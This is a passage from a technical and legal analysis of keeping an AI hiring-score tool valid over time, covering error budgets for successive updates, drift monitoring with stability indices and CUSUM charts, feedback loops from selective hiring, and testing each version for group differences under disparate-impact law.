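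5. Deploy the version only if every limit is low enough. Otherwise, keep the current one.

The confidence level rises with each update. If δ is the total risk allowed over the system's lifetime, update number r gets the share

δr = 6δ / (π²r²).

The shares never add up to more than δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With δ = 0.05, the first update gets 0.030, the second 0.0076 and the tenth 0.0003. (The full method first sets aside a small part of δ for uncertainty about the reference analysis.) Failed attempts use up their shares too, so a developer who changes one word of a prompt and tries again has to use the next, smaller share.

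This guarantees that the chance of ever deploying a version whose false-positive rate exceeds the limit under any tested condition is at most δ, no matter how many updates anyone proposes or how they choose them. The guarantee holds even if the developer sees every earlier result and dataset, because each new test uses data that didn't exist when the version being tested was frozen. The fixed reference also prevents small increases in the false-positive rate from accumulating across versions.

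Sun, Zeng and Wang tested the method on two systems, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing one update in each of ten rounds. They repeated this 20 times for each approval policy. The target false-positive rate was 0.05 and δ was 0.005.

| | Drug equivalence studies | Product experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Highest false-positive rate with no checks | 0.098 | 0.183 |
| Highest rate with continual validation | 0.045 | 0.044 |
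| Runs that exceeded 0.05 with no checks | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Runs that exceeded 0.05 with one stored test set | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Power kept under continual validation | 82% | 96% |

The last row compares the final version's power to detect real effects with the power an ideal policy achieved by deploying only valid updates that increased it. The method blocked the bad updates and approved most of the useful ones. In one run, Claude proposed checking a product experiment every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 0.17. After the method rejected this, Claude devised a stricter rule for stopping early, and the final version passed.

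The stored test set is the closest equivalent to an employer's archive set. In the drug example, it failed because it didn't include the conditions under which harmful updates went wrong. Continual validation has a milder form of the same weakness, since its guarantee covers only the conditions it simulates. Under 690 other conditions, its versions stayed within 0.05 in at least 666 and reached 0.058 at worst.

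### Applying the budget to hiring

The employer can also freeze each version before testing it, number every attempt, keep January as a fixed reference and give each successive test a smaller share of the budget, but it lacks the same supply of new data. In the drug example, the researchers tested each update on 500,000 simulated datasets under each of at least 360 conditions, or at least 180 million datasets in all. They knew the right answer for every one because they had built it in. To simulate applicants with known job performance, the employer would already have to know how applications relate to performance, which its validation study was meant to find out.

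The shrinking shares are a minor problem when data can be simulated. The easiest kind of update to approve needs 1,414 simulated datasets per condition the first time and 4,050 the thousandth time. Those extra datasets only take more computing, whereas the employer has to find more people. The next table applies the budget, with δ = 0.05, to the employer's usual test, in which the margin is 0.05 and the new version correlates at 0.90 with January's.

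| Update | Share of the budget | People needed for 80% power | Power with 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test, with no series | 0.05 | 460 | 75% |
| First | 0.030 | 550 | 67% |
| Second | 0.0076 | 800 | 45% |
| Fourth | 0.0019 | 1,040 | 28% |
| Tenth | 0.0003 | 1,360 | 13% |

By the tenth update, the employer needs about three times as many people as it would for a single test. If it still has 400, a new version would need an observed correlation of about 0.274 to pass. That is higher than the January version's correlation, even though the test is only meant to show that the new version isn't much worse.

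The archive set grows too slowly to keep up with the updates. The tenth monthly update after January arrives in November, when ratings are complete only for people hired through April. With the interview lottery, each month's hires provide about as much information as 14 people hired without using the score, so four months add 56. The employer would then have the equivalent of 456 people, a third of what it needs. Collecting the rest at that rate would take more than five years.

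Even these figures are optimistic, because the lifetime guarantee holds only if every test uses new data. An employer that reuses its archive set must also allow for what the vendor has learned from earlier results.

### How often to update

The employer can't test twelve updates a year, but it may be able to test one or two. Suppose it decides in advance how many tests it will run on one archive set and divides the 5% equally among them. The next table shows the consequences both when the vendor ignores earlier results and when it might respond to every pass or fail.

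| Tests per archive set | People needed, vendor ignores results | Power with 400 | People needed, vendor responds to results | Power with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 75% | 460 | 75% |
| 2 | 590 | 64% | 660 | 57% |
| 4 | 710 | 53% | 950 | 34% |
| 12 | 910 | 37% | 1,920 | 3% |

These numbers are somewhat too high because dividing the budget this way doesn't account for the overlap between tests that share the same people. Even so, whether the vendor responds to results makes little difference with two tests but determines whether the archive set is of any use with twelve.

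Saving up changes makes each update larger and therefore harder to compare with its predecessor, as a vendor could object, but no harder to compare with January's version. If twelve monthly updates each correlate at 0.99 with the version before, and the changes are unrelated to one another, the last one correlates at about 0.89 with January's. A single annual update containing the same changes would have the same correlation with January's version, and it would need one test instead of twelve.

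If the combined update fails, however, nobody knows which change caused the failure. The vendor can reduce this risk by first checking each change without using the ratings, such as by rescoring the fixed applications or deleting a qualification from an application to see whether the score falls. These checks use none of the error budget because they reveal nothing about who performed well.

Waiting also delays real improvements. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $10,000 a year per agent, as guessed earlier, raising the correlation by 0.02 would bring in about $170,000 a year, so a six-month delay would cost about $85,000. But with 400 people, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.02, so the employer could not reliably tell such an improvement from no change. Frequent updates make more sense when the vendor expects large gains.

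A 5% limit on the whole series may also be stricter than an employer needs. On the same guess, a version that has lost 0.05 costs about $420,000 a year until somebody replaces it, which is serious but not ruinous. An employer that accepted a 20% risk over four updates could run each test at the original 5% level, if the vendor ignored the results. It should choose both the risk limit and the margin before the first test.

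For the call-center employer, two tests per archive set is a reasonable limit, one for a planned update and one for when the provider retires the base model. The lottery needs about 29 months to supply the equivalent of 400 new people, so the employer could test an update roughly every 14 months. An employer still planning its first study could hire 650 people without using the score, rather than 400, which would take five more months and give both tests about 80% power.

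The change plan should therefore limit the number of tests instead of limiting releases to one a month. It should number every attempt, state each test's share of the error budget, and require the employer to tell the vendor only whether a version passed. Each new archive set has its own error budget, so the 5% applies to each set separately and not to all the employer's future tests combined.

An employer that hires ten times as many people could replace its archive set with about three months of hires, although it would still have to wait six months for the last ratings. It could test several updates a year. The employer that hires 50 people a month needs a vendor that will keep one version running for a year or more.

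## Monitoring for drift between updates

Even if the vendor agrees to keep a version running for a year, that version can lose validity without being changed. The employer can't detect this with the archive set, because it contains the same 400 applications and ratings every month. The January version's scores will still correlate at 0.25 with those ratings, however badly they predict the performance of people who apply today. The employer needs separate checks on current applicants.

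### Three kinds of drift

A change in applicants means that a different mix of people applies, but a given application still predicts the same performance. Suppose a rival call center closes and hundreds of its experienced agents apply, so that scores bunch near the top. If the standard deviation of scores falls by a fifth, the correlation with ratings falls from 0.25 to about 0.20 because the scores vary less, as in range restriction. The tool still predicts each applicant's performance as well as it did before.

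A change in the job or the criterion alters what counts as good performance or how the employer measures it. The employer may move its agents from telephone to chat, or tell supervisors to rate speed instead of courtesy. Changing what supervisors rate can lower the correlation even if every agent works as before.

The link between scores and performance has changed when the same application, for the same job, tends to come from a different kind of worker than before. Writing a careful application that answered the advertisement point by point used to take effort, so the people who did it were probably more diligent than average. Now anyone can produce one in a minute with a chatbot.

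The best evidence of such a change comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to measure how closely proposals for coding jobs addressed the job post. Before chatbots were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After chatbots spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion among the people hired. In a simulation based on the earlier data, when this information was removed altogether, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

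Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed 5.8 million bids on the same site around April 2023, when the site gave some members a tool that wrote proposals. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had written the least tailored proposals gained most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and also affected proposals written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which proposals had used it. Employers relied more on freelancers' reputation scores, and Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall share of jobs completed.

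Human employers noticed the change and adapted, which a frozen version cannot do. If its prompt rewards tailored prose, the frozen version will keep rewarding such prose. The call-center employer should still be cautious about the size of the effect, because one-off freelance jobs differ from permanent ones and an employer's reply does not measure job performance.

In Campion's experience, by contrast, candidates who used AI to write their answers were weaker and scored too low to be hired, because the answers were generic. But those were highly skilled jobs with few places. He warns that for low-skill jobs, such answers may be good enough to hide serious weaknesses, such as poor basic language skills. Customer support is probably closer to the low-skill case.

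### Validity and time on the job

Personnel psychologists have long argued about a related decline, in which a test taken once predicts the same people's performance less well as time passes. *Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) collected studies that had correlated a test with later performance on at least three occasions. The correlation fell in 44 of 54 such series, by an average of 0.15. In the series that could be corrected for both range restriction and unreliable performance measures, the median fall was 0.29. Even the smaller fall would lower the call-center employer's correlation from 0.25 to 0.10.

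Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, replied that few of these studies had tested real selection procedures against real job performance. Many used college grades or laboratory tasks, some of which lasted an hour or two. Barrett and colleagues also objected that the strict entry rules had excluded much relevant workplace data.

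Newer workplace evidence supports the critics, at least for tests of general mental ability. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, analyzed data on 10,088 people in 31 military jobs and found that the enlistment test predicted performance about equally well regardless of length of service. Validity can still decline in other settings, such as when predicting college grades. Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, examined why. They had up to four years of high-school test scores and four years of college grades for the same students, so they could separate the effect of a score's age from the effect of when a grade was earned. Most of the decline came from changes over time in what determined good grades, and the age of the score mattered little.

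None of this research concerns a language model's score of an application form, so the employer can't assume either stability or decline. This dispute is about how long someone has been in the job, whereas drift is about when they applied. If the employer mixes six-month ratings with annual ones, a decline with time on the job could look like drift, so it should monitor only ratings taken at six months. It could also rate the archive-set members again at 18 months to learn whether the first ratings overstate the tool's long-term value.

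### What to check, and in what order

The quickest checks say least about performance, so the employer needs several.

| Check | Data each month | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: length, blank fields, file types, source of applicants | 1,000 applications | None | A change in the job |
| Distribution of scores | 1,000 scores | None | A change in which people get the high scores |
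| Agreement with trained reviewers who can't see the scores | 100 applications drawn at random | About two weeks | Anything that misleads both the reviewers and the model |
| Supervisor ratings | 50 hires | Six months | Small declines, and how rejected applicants would have done |

It should also track selection rates by group, which requires its own methods.

Medicine has faced this problem for longer and has not solved it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists changes in patients, equipment and clinical practice among the reasons deployed models deteriorate. It adds that clinicians often check only average performance, and do so sporadically and by hand. The paper excludes language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler prediction models.

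*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and stability, while organizations that use a product check that it is safe in their own setting. A similar split makes sense in hiring, because a vendor can check for score shifts across all its customers, but only the employer has the job performance ratings.

### The population stability index

Lenders use the population stability index to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble those on whom they built a scoring model. It works equally well for hiring scores. The employer divides the January scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band, p, with the current share, q:

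index = sum over bands of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

In the next table, the bands are the fifths of the January scores, and by June many more applicants score highly.

| Band of January scores | January share | June share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
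| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

The rule of thumb in *Metric Hub* (2026) is that an index below 0.1 indicates a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor change, and anything higher a significant one. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) states that industry more often uses cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.25, and that neither has a statistical basis. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by nm / (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of people in the two samples, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bands minus one. The same index can therefore be strong evidence of change in large samples but easily explained by chance in small ones.

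With 1,000 applicants in each month and five bands, any index above about 0.019 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so 0.135 is certainly not due to chance. With 50 hires in each of two months, the index would exceed the usual cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.25 about 64% and 18% of the time, even if the population had not changed. An employer that applied the 0.10 cutoff to its hires would therefore investigate random variation in most months.

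Significance tests have the opposite weakness in large samples. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes Du Pisanie and Visagie's argument that lenders have so much data that they can detect minuscule shifts. It is more useful to ask whether a shift is large enough to harm the predictions. An employer could follow this advice by choosing the smallest index value worth investigating, then checking that its sample is large enough to measure it.

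Monitoring for drift needs to limit false alarms. Testing 20 features of the applications every week at the 5% level gives about one false alarm a week. To reduce these, *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* includes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence from each feature when only a few appear to have changed.

Even a well-calibrated alarm does not prove that validity has fallen. The June scores could have risen because experienced agents lost their jobs elsewhere, and the tool may still rank them well. If a software change added ten points to every score, the index would be large even though nobody's rank had changed.

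A low drift index does not rule out a loss of validity. If the job moves from telephone to chat, applications and scores can stay the same while the scores stop predicting anything useful. If the vendor reports scores as percentiles within each month, a fifth of applicants will fall into each band every month by construction, so the index will always be zero.

### Adding up small signs of decline

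A monthly significance test uses only that month's data, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting fall. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart accumulates evidence across months. Factories have long used these charts to detect machines slipping out of adjustment.

The employer could use one to track agreement with its human reviewers. Campion puts the correlation between two trained raters at about 0.60, and finds that machine scores agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Suppose the tool's scores normally correlate at 0.60 with the reviewers' marks on 100 applications a month, and the employer wants to detect a fall to 0.50. The chart works as follows:

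1. Convert each month's correlation with Fisher's transformation, which turns 0.60 into 0.693 and 0.50 into 0.549.
2. Take the midpoint, 0.621, as the reference value.
3. Each month, subtract the new value from 0.621 and add the result to a running total.
4. If the total is negative, reset it to zero, so that good months can't hide later bad ones.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes 0.20.

| Month | Correlation | Converted value | Running total |
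|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.725 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.604 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.709 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.576 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.549 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.536 | 0.202: alarm |

No single month here would have failed an ordinary one-sided test, which flags only correlations below about 0.48. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every six or seven years and takes about three and a half months, on average, to detect the fall. A lower threshold would detect it sooner but give more false alarms.

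The reviewers can make the same mistakes as the tool. If both score AI-written applications highly, their agreement will hold steady or even rise while both get worse at predicting performance. Detecting that decline requires ratings of actual work.

### How long a loss of validity can go unnoticed

Suppose the true correlation falls overnight from 0.25 to 0.10. People in the top fifth would then perform 0.14 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.35. If a standard deviation of performance is worth $10,000 a year, as guessed earlier, the loss on 600 hires is about $1.3 million a year. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the employer needs

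n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.84) / (0.2554 − 0.1003))² + 3 ≈ 260 hires.

At 50 hires a month, that takes a little over five months, and the last ratings arrive six months later, so the employer would find out after about 11 months.

This calculation applies only to people hired without using the score. Among ordinary hires, range restriction reduces the expected correlation to 0.12 before the fall and 0.05 after it. The difference is so small that the employer needs about 1,150 hires and 29 months to detect it. Even if the score became useless, detecting the change would take about 430 ordinary hires, or 15 months.

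| Whose ratings the employer uses | Hires needed | Months until the last rating |
|---|---|---|
| People hired without using the score | 260 | 11 |
| Hires from the interview lottery and the top scorers, weighted | 930 | 25 |
| Ordinary hires from the top fifth | 1,150 | 29 |
| Ordinary hires pooled across ten similar employers | 1,150 | 8 |

A CUSUM chart of each month's correlation among ordinary hires would take an average of about 19 months to detect a decline, including the wait for ratings, if it gave false alarms as rarely as the reviewer chart. Some declines would take much longer to detect.

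These figures all assume the original correlation was exactly 0.25, but that number is an estimate from 400 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate raises the 260 to about 730 and the 1,150 to about 3,400, which is more than five years of hiring. The employer can instead check whether the current correlation is high enough to justify using the tool, which doesn't depend on the old estimate.

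Pooling is the only option in the table that gives an answer within a year while employers keep selecting by score. It requires similar jobs, comparable rating forms and the same version at every employer. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, separate data stores, privacy concerns and organizational problems will probably limit this kind of monitoring in medicine. Employers will probably be at least as reluctant as hospitals to share their records, but a vendor could instead collect just each customer's monthly correlation and number of hires.

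### Learning only from the people the tool selected

Retraining the model on recent hires is a natural response to drift, but it can preserve earlier mistakes because the data include only people whom earlier versions scored highly. Suppose the tool gives low scores to applicants from restaurant work. The employer hires almost none of them, so it has too few ratings to show that they would be good at the job, and the retrained model keeps rejecting them. Retraining can also lead a model to drop a useful predictor. If everyone hired has call-center experience, the employer can't tell from their ratings whether this experience matters.

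Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a remedy on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, and only 10% of the people they interviewed were eventually hired. The study trained two models on the applicants from 2016 and 2017, then let them choose interviewees from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, retraining after every 100 applicants:

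- The conventional model picked the people most likely to be hired if interviewed.
- The exploring model added a bonus for unusual applicants, about whom it had the least information. Its score was the predicted chance of being hired plus 1.96 times a measure of how far the person's characteristics differed from those in the training data.

Li and colleagues couldn't observe how applicants rejected by recruiters would have done in an interview, so they estimated it by giving more weight to interviewed applicants with similar résumés. On that estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the conventional model's choices and 27% of the exploring model's. Both models also did better than the recruiters under two other methods, one limited to applicants who had been interviewed and one based on the random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. The exploring model also chose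 a much more diverse group. It used race and sex as inputs, which would be legally risky in practice, but a version without them did only slightly worse.

Exploration therefore had a short-run disadvantage, and neither model showed any sign of learning over 16 months of real data. Exploration did better in a simulation of drift, in which one group of applicants steadily improved during 2018 until the company would have hired all of them. When that group was Black applicants, whom the conventional model rarely selected, that model took much longer to detect the improvement. The exploring model was already selecting some Black applicants for interviews and soon selected them almost exclusively.

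The outcome in this study was whether applicants were hired, not how well they did the job. Only 296 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, too few to build a model on. The results are good evidence that a model should sometimes select applicants whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, but weaker evidence of how much this would improve a workforce.

For the call-center employer, the interview lottery is a better form of exploration than an exploring model that retrains after every 100 applicants. The model would create about ten versions a month, and nobody could validate them. It also chooses people by a fixed rule, so some applicants have no chance of selection and no weighting can make the hires represent them. The lottery gives every applicant a known chance and keeps the version the same.

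### Applicants who adapt to the tool

Applicants change their behavior to suit what they think a tool rewards, and retraining then adjusts the model to that behavior. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied what happens when software tells rejected applicants how to improve. In their example, a company's model for screening software engineers has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

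If the company recommends the degree, applicants who follow the advice learn something, and later models will probably still give the degree weight. If it recommends more GitHub activity, applicants can install a program that posts meaningless changes every day. Once many of them do, activity no longer indicates skill, and the next model gives it no weight. The company may then again reject applicants who followed its advice.

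König and colleagues prove that advice can invalidate itself in this way when it targets signs of being qualified rather than causes of it. In their experiments, advice from two common methods often did so. Advice from a method that recommended only real improvements remained valid across a wide range of conditions.

Even if the call-center employer gives no advice, applicants will trade guesses about which phrases score well. The employer can limit the damage by scoring things that are hard to fake. A short supervised exercise is harder to outsource to a chatbot than a cover letter, and a work history can be checked. If the employer does give feedback, telling applicants to "get some experience with customers" will help them more, and harm the tool less, than telling them to "mention customers more often".

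### Responding to an alarm

An alarm should start an investigation, not an automatic retraining. The employer can work through the cheap explanations first:

1. Rescore the fixed applications. If their scores have moved, someone has changed the version, and the rollback terms of the change plan apply.
2. Check for faults in the data, such as a broken form or a job board that has stopped sending part of the résumé.
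3. Find out which applicants account for the change. In the June example, half of the index came from the emptying of the lowest band, which might point to chatbots rescuing weak applications or to a new minimum requirement in the advertisement.
4. Ask supervisors whether the work or the rating form has changed.
5. Look at the ratings that have come in so far, even if there are too few for a firm answer.

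If only the mix of applicants has changed, the employer can usually keep the current version. It should give more weight to the members of the archive set who resemble current applicants and check that the correlation still holds. If the job has changed, the employer can recalculate the correlation using the parts of the stored ratings that still matter, and start collecting new ratings if too few of those parts remain.

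A change in the link is the hardest to deal with because it makes the archive set misleading. Applications written before chatbots can't show how well any version scores applications written with them. A retrained version could pass every test in the change plan and still fail on current applicants, so the employer needs new outcome data from them.

The employer can collect evidence faster by enlarging the interview lottery. Giving 100 of the 200 monthly interviews to randomly chosen applicants, up from 40, would roughly double the information from each month's hires and shorten the wait to detect a fall in the correlation to 0.10 from about 25 months to 15. If the alarm turned out to be false, the larger lottery would have lowered hires' average performance by about 0.1 standard deviations. Dropping the score altogether would lower performance more, and even a correlation of 0.10 is better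 than chance. The case for keeping the score is weaker if the tool has an adverse impact, because the employer may then have to defend a score that it has reason to doubt.

The change plan should name the person who investigates an alarm, set a deadline and require a written decision, even if the decision is to do nothing. An alarm that nobody followed up would be strong evidence that the procedure was overdue for the review the EEOC guidelines expect.

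## Checking group differences for each version

An employer can check whether a version favors one group as soon as a hiring round closes, using its records of who applied and who got an interview. It does not need to wait for job ratings. But it can reach opposite conclusions from the same records, depending on whether it counts by version or by year.

### How a yearly total can mislead

Suppose the call-center employer uses a fixed passing score instead of taking the top 20%. It uses two versions in a year and scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups with each version.

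| | Group A interviews | Group B interviews | Ratio of rates | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 200 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 3.6 |
| Whole year | 400 of 2,000 | 340 of 2,000 | 0.85 | 2.4 |

The last column is the difference between the two rates divided by its standard error. For version 2, that is

z = (0.20 − 0.14) / √(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 3.6,

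where 0.17 is the interview rate for both groups together. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 2,000 tries. Yet the ratio for the whole year passes the four-fifths rule, so an employer that looked only at the annual ratio would find nothing wrong. At group A's rate, 60 more people from group B would have had interviews.

The annual z of 2.4 is still significant at the 5% level, so an employer that also ran a significance test would detect a problem but not learn which version was responsible. With a smaller share of the year's scores coming from version 2, the test could miss the problem entirely. If version 1 had scored three times as many people, the annual ratio would be 0.93 and z would be 1.7, which is not significant.

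A yearly total can also show a group difference that no single version has. Suppose a lenient version selects 30% of each group's applicants for interview and a strict one selects 10%. If 700 of group A's 1,000 applicants apply under the lenient version, but only 300 of group B's 1,000 do, the annual rates are 24% and 16%. The ratio is 0.67 and z is 4.5, although each version selected both groups at the same rate.

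### When each version has too few applicants

Counting by version has the opposite weakness. In a month with 1,000 applicants, a group that makes up a tenth of the pool has 100 applicants, and a fair version should put about 20 of them in the top fifth. Chance alone will put 16 or fewer there in about 18% of months, so a fair version would fail the four-fifths rule about two months a year. A significance test gives fewer false alarms, but it would detect a version with a true ratio of 0.75 only about one month in five.

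The standard solution is the Mantel-Haenszel test, which combines the evidence without mixing the applicants:

1. For each version, multiply the group's number of applicants by the overall interview rate. This is how many interviews the group should expect.
2. Subtract the expected number from the actual number.
3. Add up these differences across versions.
4. Divide the total by the square root of the summed variances.

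The variance for one version is n₁n₂s(N − s) / (N²(N − 1)), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, s is the number of interviews and N is the number of applicants. In the next table, the smaller group has 100 of the 1,000 applicants each month.

| Version | Interviews for the smaller group | Expected | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 16 | 20 | −4 | −1.1 |
| February | 14 | 20 | −6 | −1.6 |
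| March | 19 | 20 | −1 | −0.3 |
| April | 15 | 20 | −5 | −1.3 |
| May | 17 | 20 | −3 | −0.8 |
| June | 13 | 20 | −7 | −1.8 |
| Combined | 94 | 120 | −26 | −2.8 |

No single month's gap is significant, but six fair versions would produce a combined gap this large only about once in 200 tries. The test compares people only with others scored by the same version, so it gives a z of exactly 0 in the example of the lenient and strict versions.

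The combined test can still miss a single bad version. In the first example it gives a z of 2.4, the same as the yearly total, and if two versions favored opposite groups, their differences could cancel out entirely. The employer should also test whether the versions differ. To do this, it squares each version's z, adds the squares, subtracts the square of the combined z, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of versions minus one. In the first example the result is 6.8 with one degree of freedom. If the versions did not differ, a value that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the employer should report version 2 separately.

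Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level would produce too many false alarms. For its own monitoring, the employer can therefore flag a version only when its z exceeds about 2.9, as version 2's does. But an applicant who sues over one version has no reason to correct for the other eleven, so a z between 2 and 2.9 is still worth showing to a lawyer.

### Measuring selection rates before release

The employer can avoid most of the small-sample problem by having a new version score last year's 12,000 applications before release. Calculating selection rates doesn't require job ratings, so the employer can use every past applicant, including those it rejected. A group that makes up a tenth of the pool would have 1,200 people, and about 240 of them would be in the top fifth if selection rates were equal. If the group's true selection rate were 0.75 times that of other applicants, the number would be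 about 185, which gives a z of 4.2. At the price Purdue paid to score its applicants' statements, scoring all 12,000 applications would cost about $250.

The archive set of 400 is a poor substitute. It might include 40 people from that group, and with so few, a fair version would fail the four-fifths rule about 27% of the time. The set also isn't a random sample of applicants. The employer should therefore run the 80% check in its change plan on a full year of applications and use the archive set only for testing validity.

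Applicants usually report their race and sex voluntarily, and some decline. The employer should store the answers separately from the applications, let only the analyst link them, and never send them to the vendor. It also has to keep checking each group's rates after a version is released, because this year's applicants may differ from last year's.

A low ratio could mean that one group has less relevant experience on average or that the model is reacting to names. To separate these explanations, Castleman and colleagues reworded copies of a résumé without changing the qualifications and gave each a name or award that signaled a Black or white man or woman. A model choosing between two such copies should pick each group half the time. Several models did not, and some favored Black and women candidates for software engineering jobs. A new base model could therefore shift group differences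 in either direction. An employer can repeat this test on every version with its own job postings. If a name alone changes the score, the employer should fix that, whichever group benefits.

### Equally accurate models with different group effects

Retraining rarely produces a single best model. A vendor can change the random starting point, the sample of training examples or the wording of the prompt and get several models that predict equally well but give the same person different scores. Machine-learning researchers call this model multiplicity.

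In the call-center example, two equally valid versions whose scores correlate at 0.90 give about 600 of the year's 2,400 interviews to different people. If the applicants divide into two equal groups, a net shift of only about 70 interviews to the group with the lower interview rate raises the ratio of the two rates from 0.80 to 0.90. A vendor that trains ten candidate versions may well have one with a noticeably smaller group difference and no loss of validity.

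Li and colleagues trained two models on the same applicants, and the models selected very different groups. The model with the more diverse selections also had a lower estimated hiring rate, so the two models are not a clear example of multiplicity.

Multiplicity matters at the third step of a disparate-impact case, where the applicant tries to show that an equally effective alternative would have less impact. When a test stayed the same for years, the applicant had to find or invent that alternative. A vendor that retrains every month already has alternatives on its own computers that cost the same, along with records of how each one performed.

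This evidence could count even under the Justice Department's narrow reading of the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that when an alternative "comes with no downside", an employer that rejects it is more likely to have wanted the disparity. The office also wrote that an employer's choice should stand where the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is "reasonably debatable". The parties will seldom dispute the relative costs of two models from the same training run, so they will argue about effectiveness.

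The differences a vendor sees among candidate versions during development may be luck and may vanish with new applicants, especially if the sample is small. Suppose ten candidate versions all have a true ratio of 0.80 and their scores correlate with one another at 0.90. Among 400 people in two equal groups, the best-looking version would show a ratio of about 0.95 on average, and the whole improvement would be chance. Among 12,000 applicants, it would show about 0.83. The possibility of luck is therefore enough to reject a claim based on a few hundred people, but it is a weak objection to one based on a full year of applications. To guard against the remaining luck, the employer can choose a version using half the year's applications and confirm the result on the other half.

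The objection is stronger against the claim that the models are equally accurate. With 400 rated people, the margin of error on the difference between two such models' correlations is about 0.04. An applicant would struggle to prove that the rejected model was as accurate as the chosen one, as would an employer trying to prove that it was less accurate, so the outcome in court might depend on who has the burden of proof.

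The employer should not compare all ten candidate models on the archive set, since that would use up the error budget it needs for approving updates. It could first compare the models' selection rates by racial group, which requires no ratings, and then use one of the archive set's two planned tests on the model it prefers. But choosing a model partly for its effect on racial groups may itself be illegal.

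### Whether choosing by group results is discrimination

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. Black candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well then sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor. It held that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

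A large gap in pass rates alone did not meet that standard. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, and it had no such evidence. Version 2's ratio of 0.70 would therefore not be enough by itself to justify canceling that version's results. An employer with poor validity evidence for a version has a stronger basis for discarding it than one with good evidence, because it could not have defended that version in court.

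Title VII separately bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even to reduce group differences.

Choosing among models before anyone has used them is a harder case. The best argument that it differs from *Ricci* is the Court's statement in that decision that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The firefighters had studied for months for an exam whose rules the city had announced, and the city then took away what they had earned. Applicants have not yet earned anything under a model that the employer has not released, and the released model will apply the same rule to all of them. It would also be strange for Congress to make employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative while forbidding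 them to look for one.

The opposing view is that only motive matters, regardless of timing. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if it is meant to change the racial balance. A vendor that tests ten models on last year's applicants can list who would gain or lose an interview under each, so choosing a model is less abstract than writing a new exam. Searching for a model until the ratio reaches 0.80 also resembles a quota, whenever the search takes place.

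The first view has better support in existing law. The office did not discuss the Court's passage about test design. It supported its broad statement about motive by citing a voting-rights decision about government actors and a justice's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school-admissions case. But the office's opinion guides federal enforcement, and the present Court might extend *Ricci* in a suitable case. An employer that chooses a model for its group results takes a real risk, although probably a smaller one than New Haven took.

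Frequent updates also make it harder to say whether a change came before or after the results, because each release comes before the next applicants' results but after the last applicants'. Someone from group A could therefore argue that the employer replaced the January version because too many people from that group passed. The employer can answer that it honored every result under the January version and changed only later rounds. For the same reason, it should not use the rollback terms in its change plan to rescore an open round because of group results.

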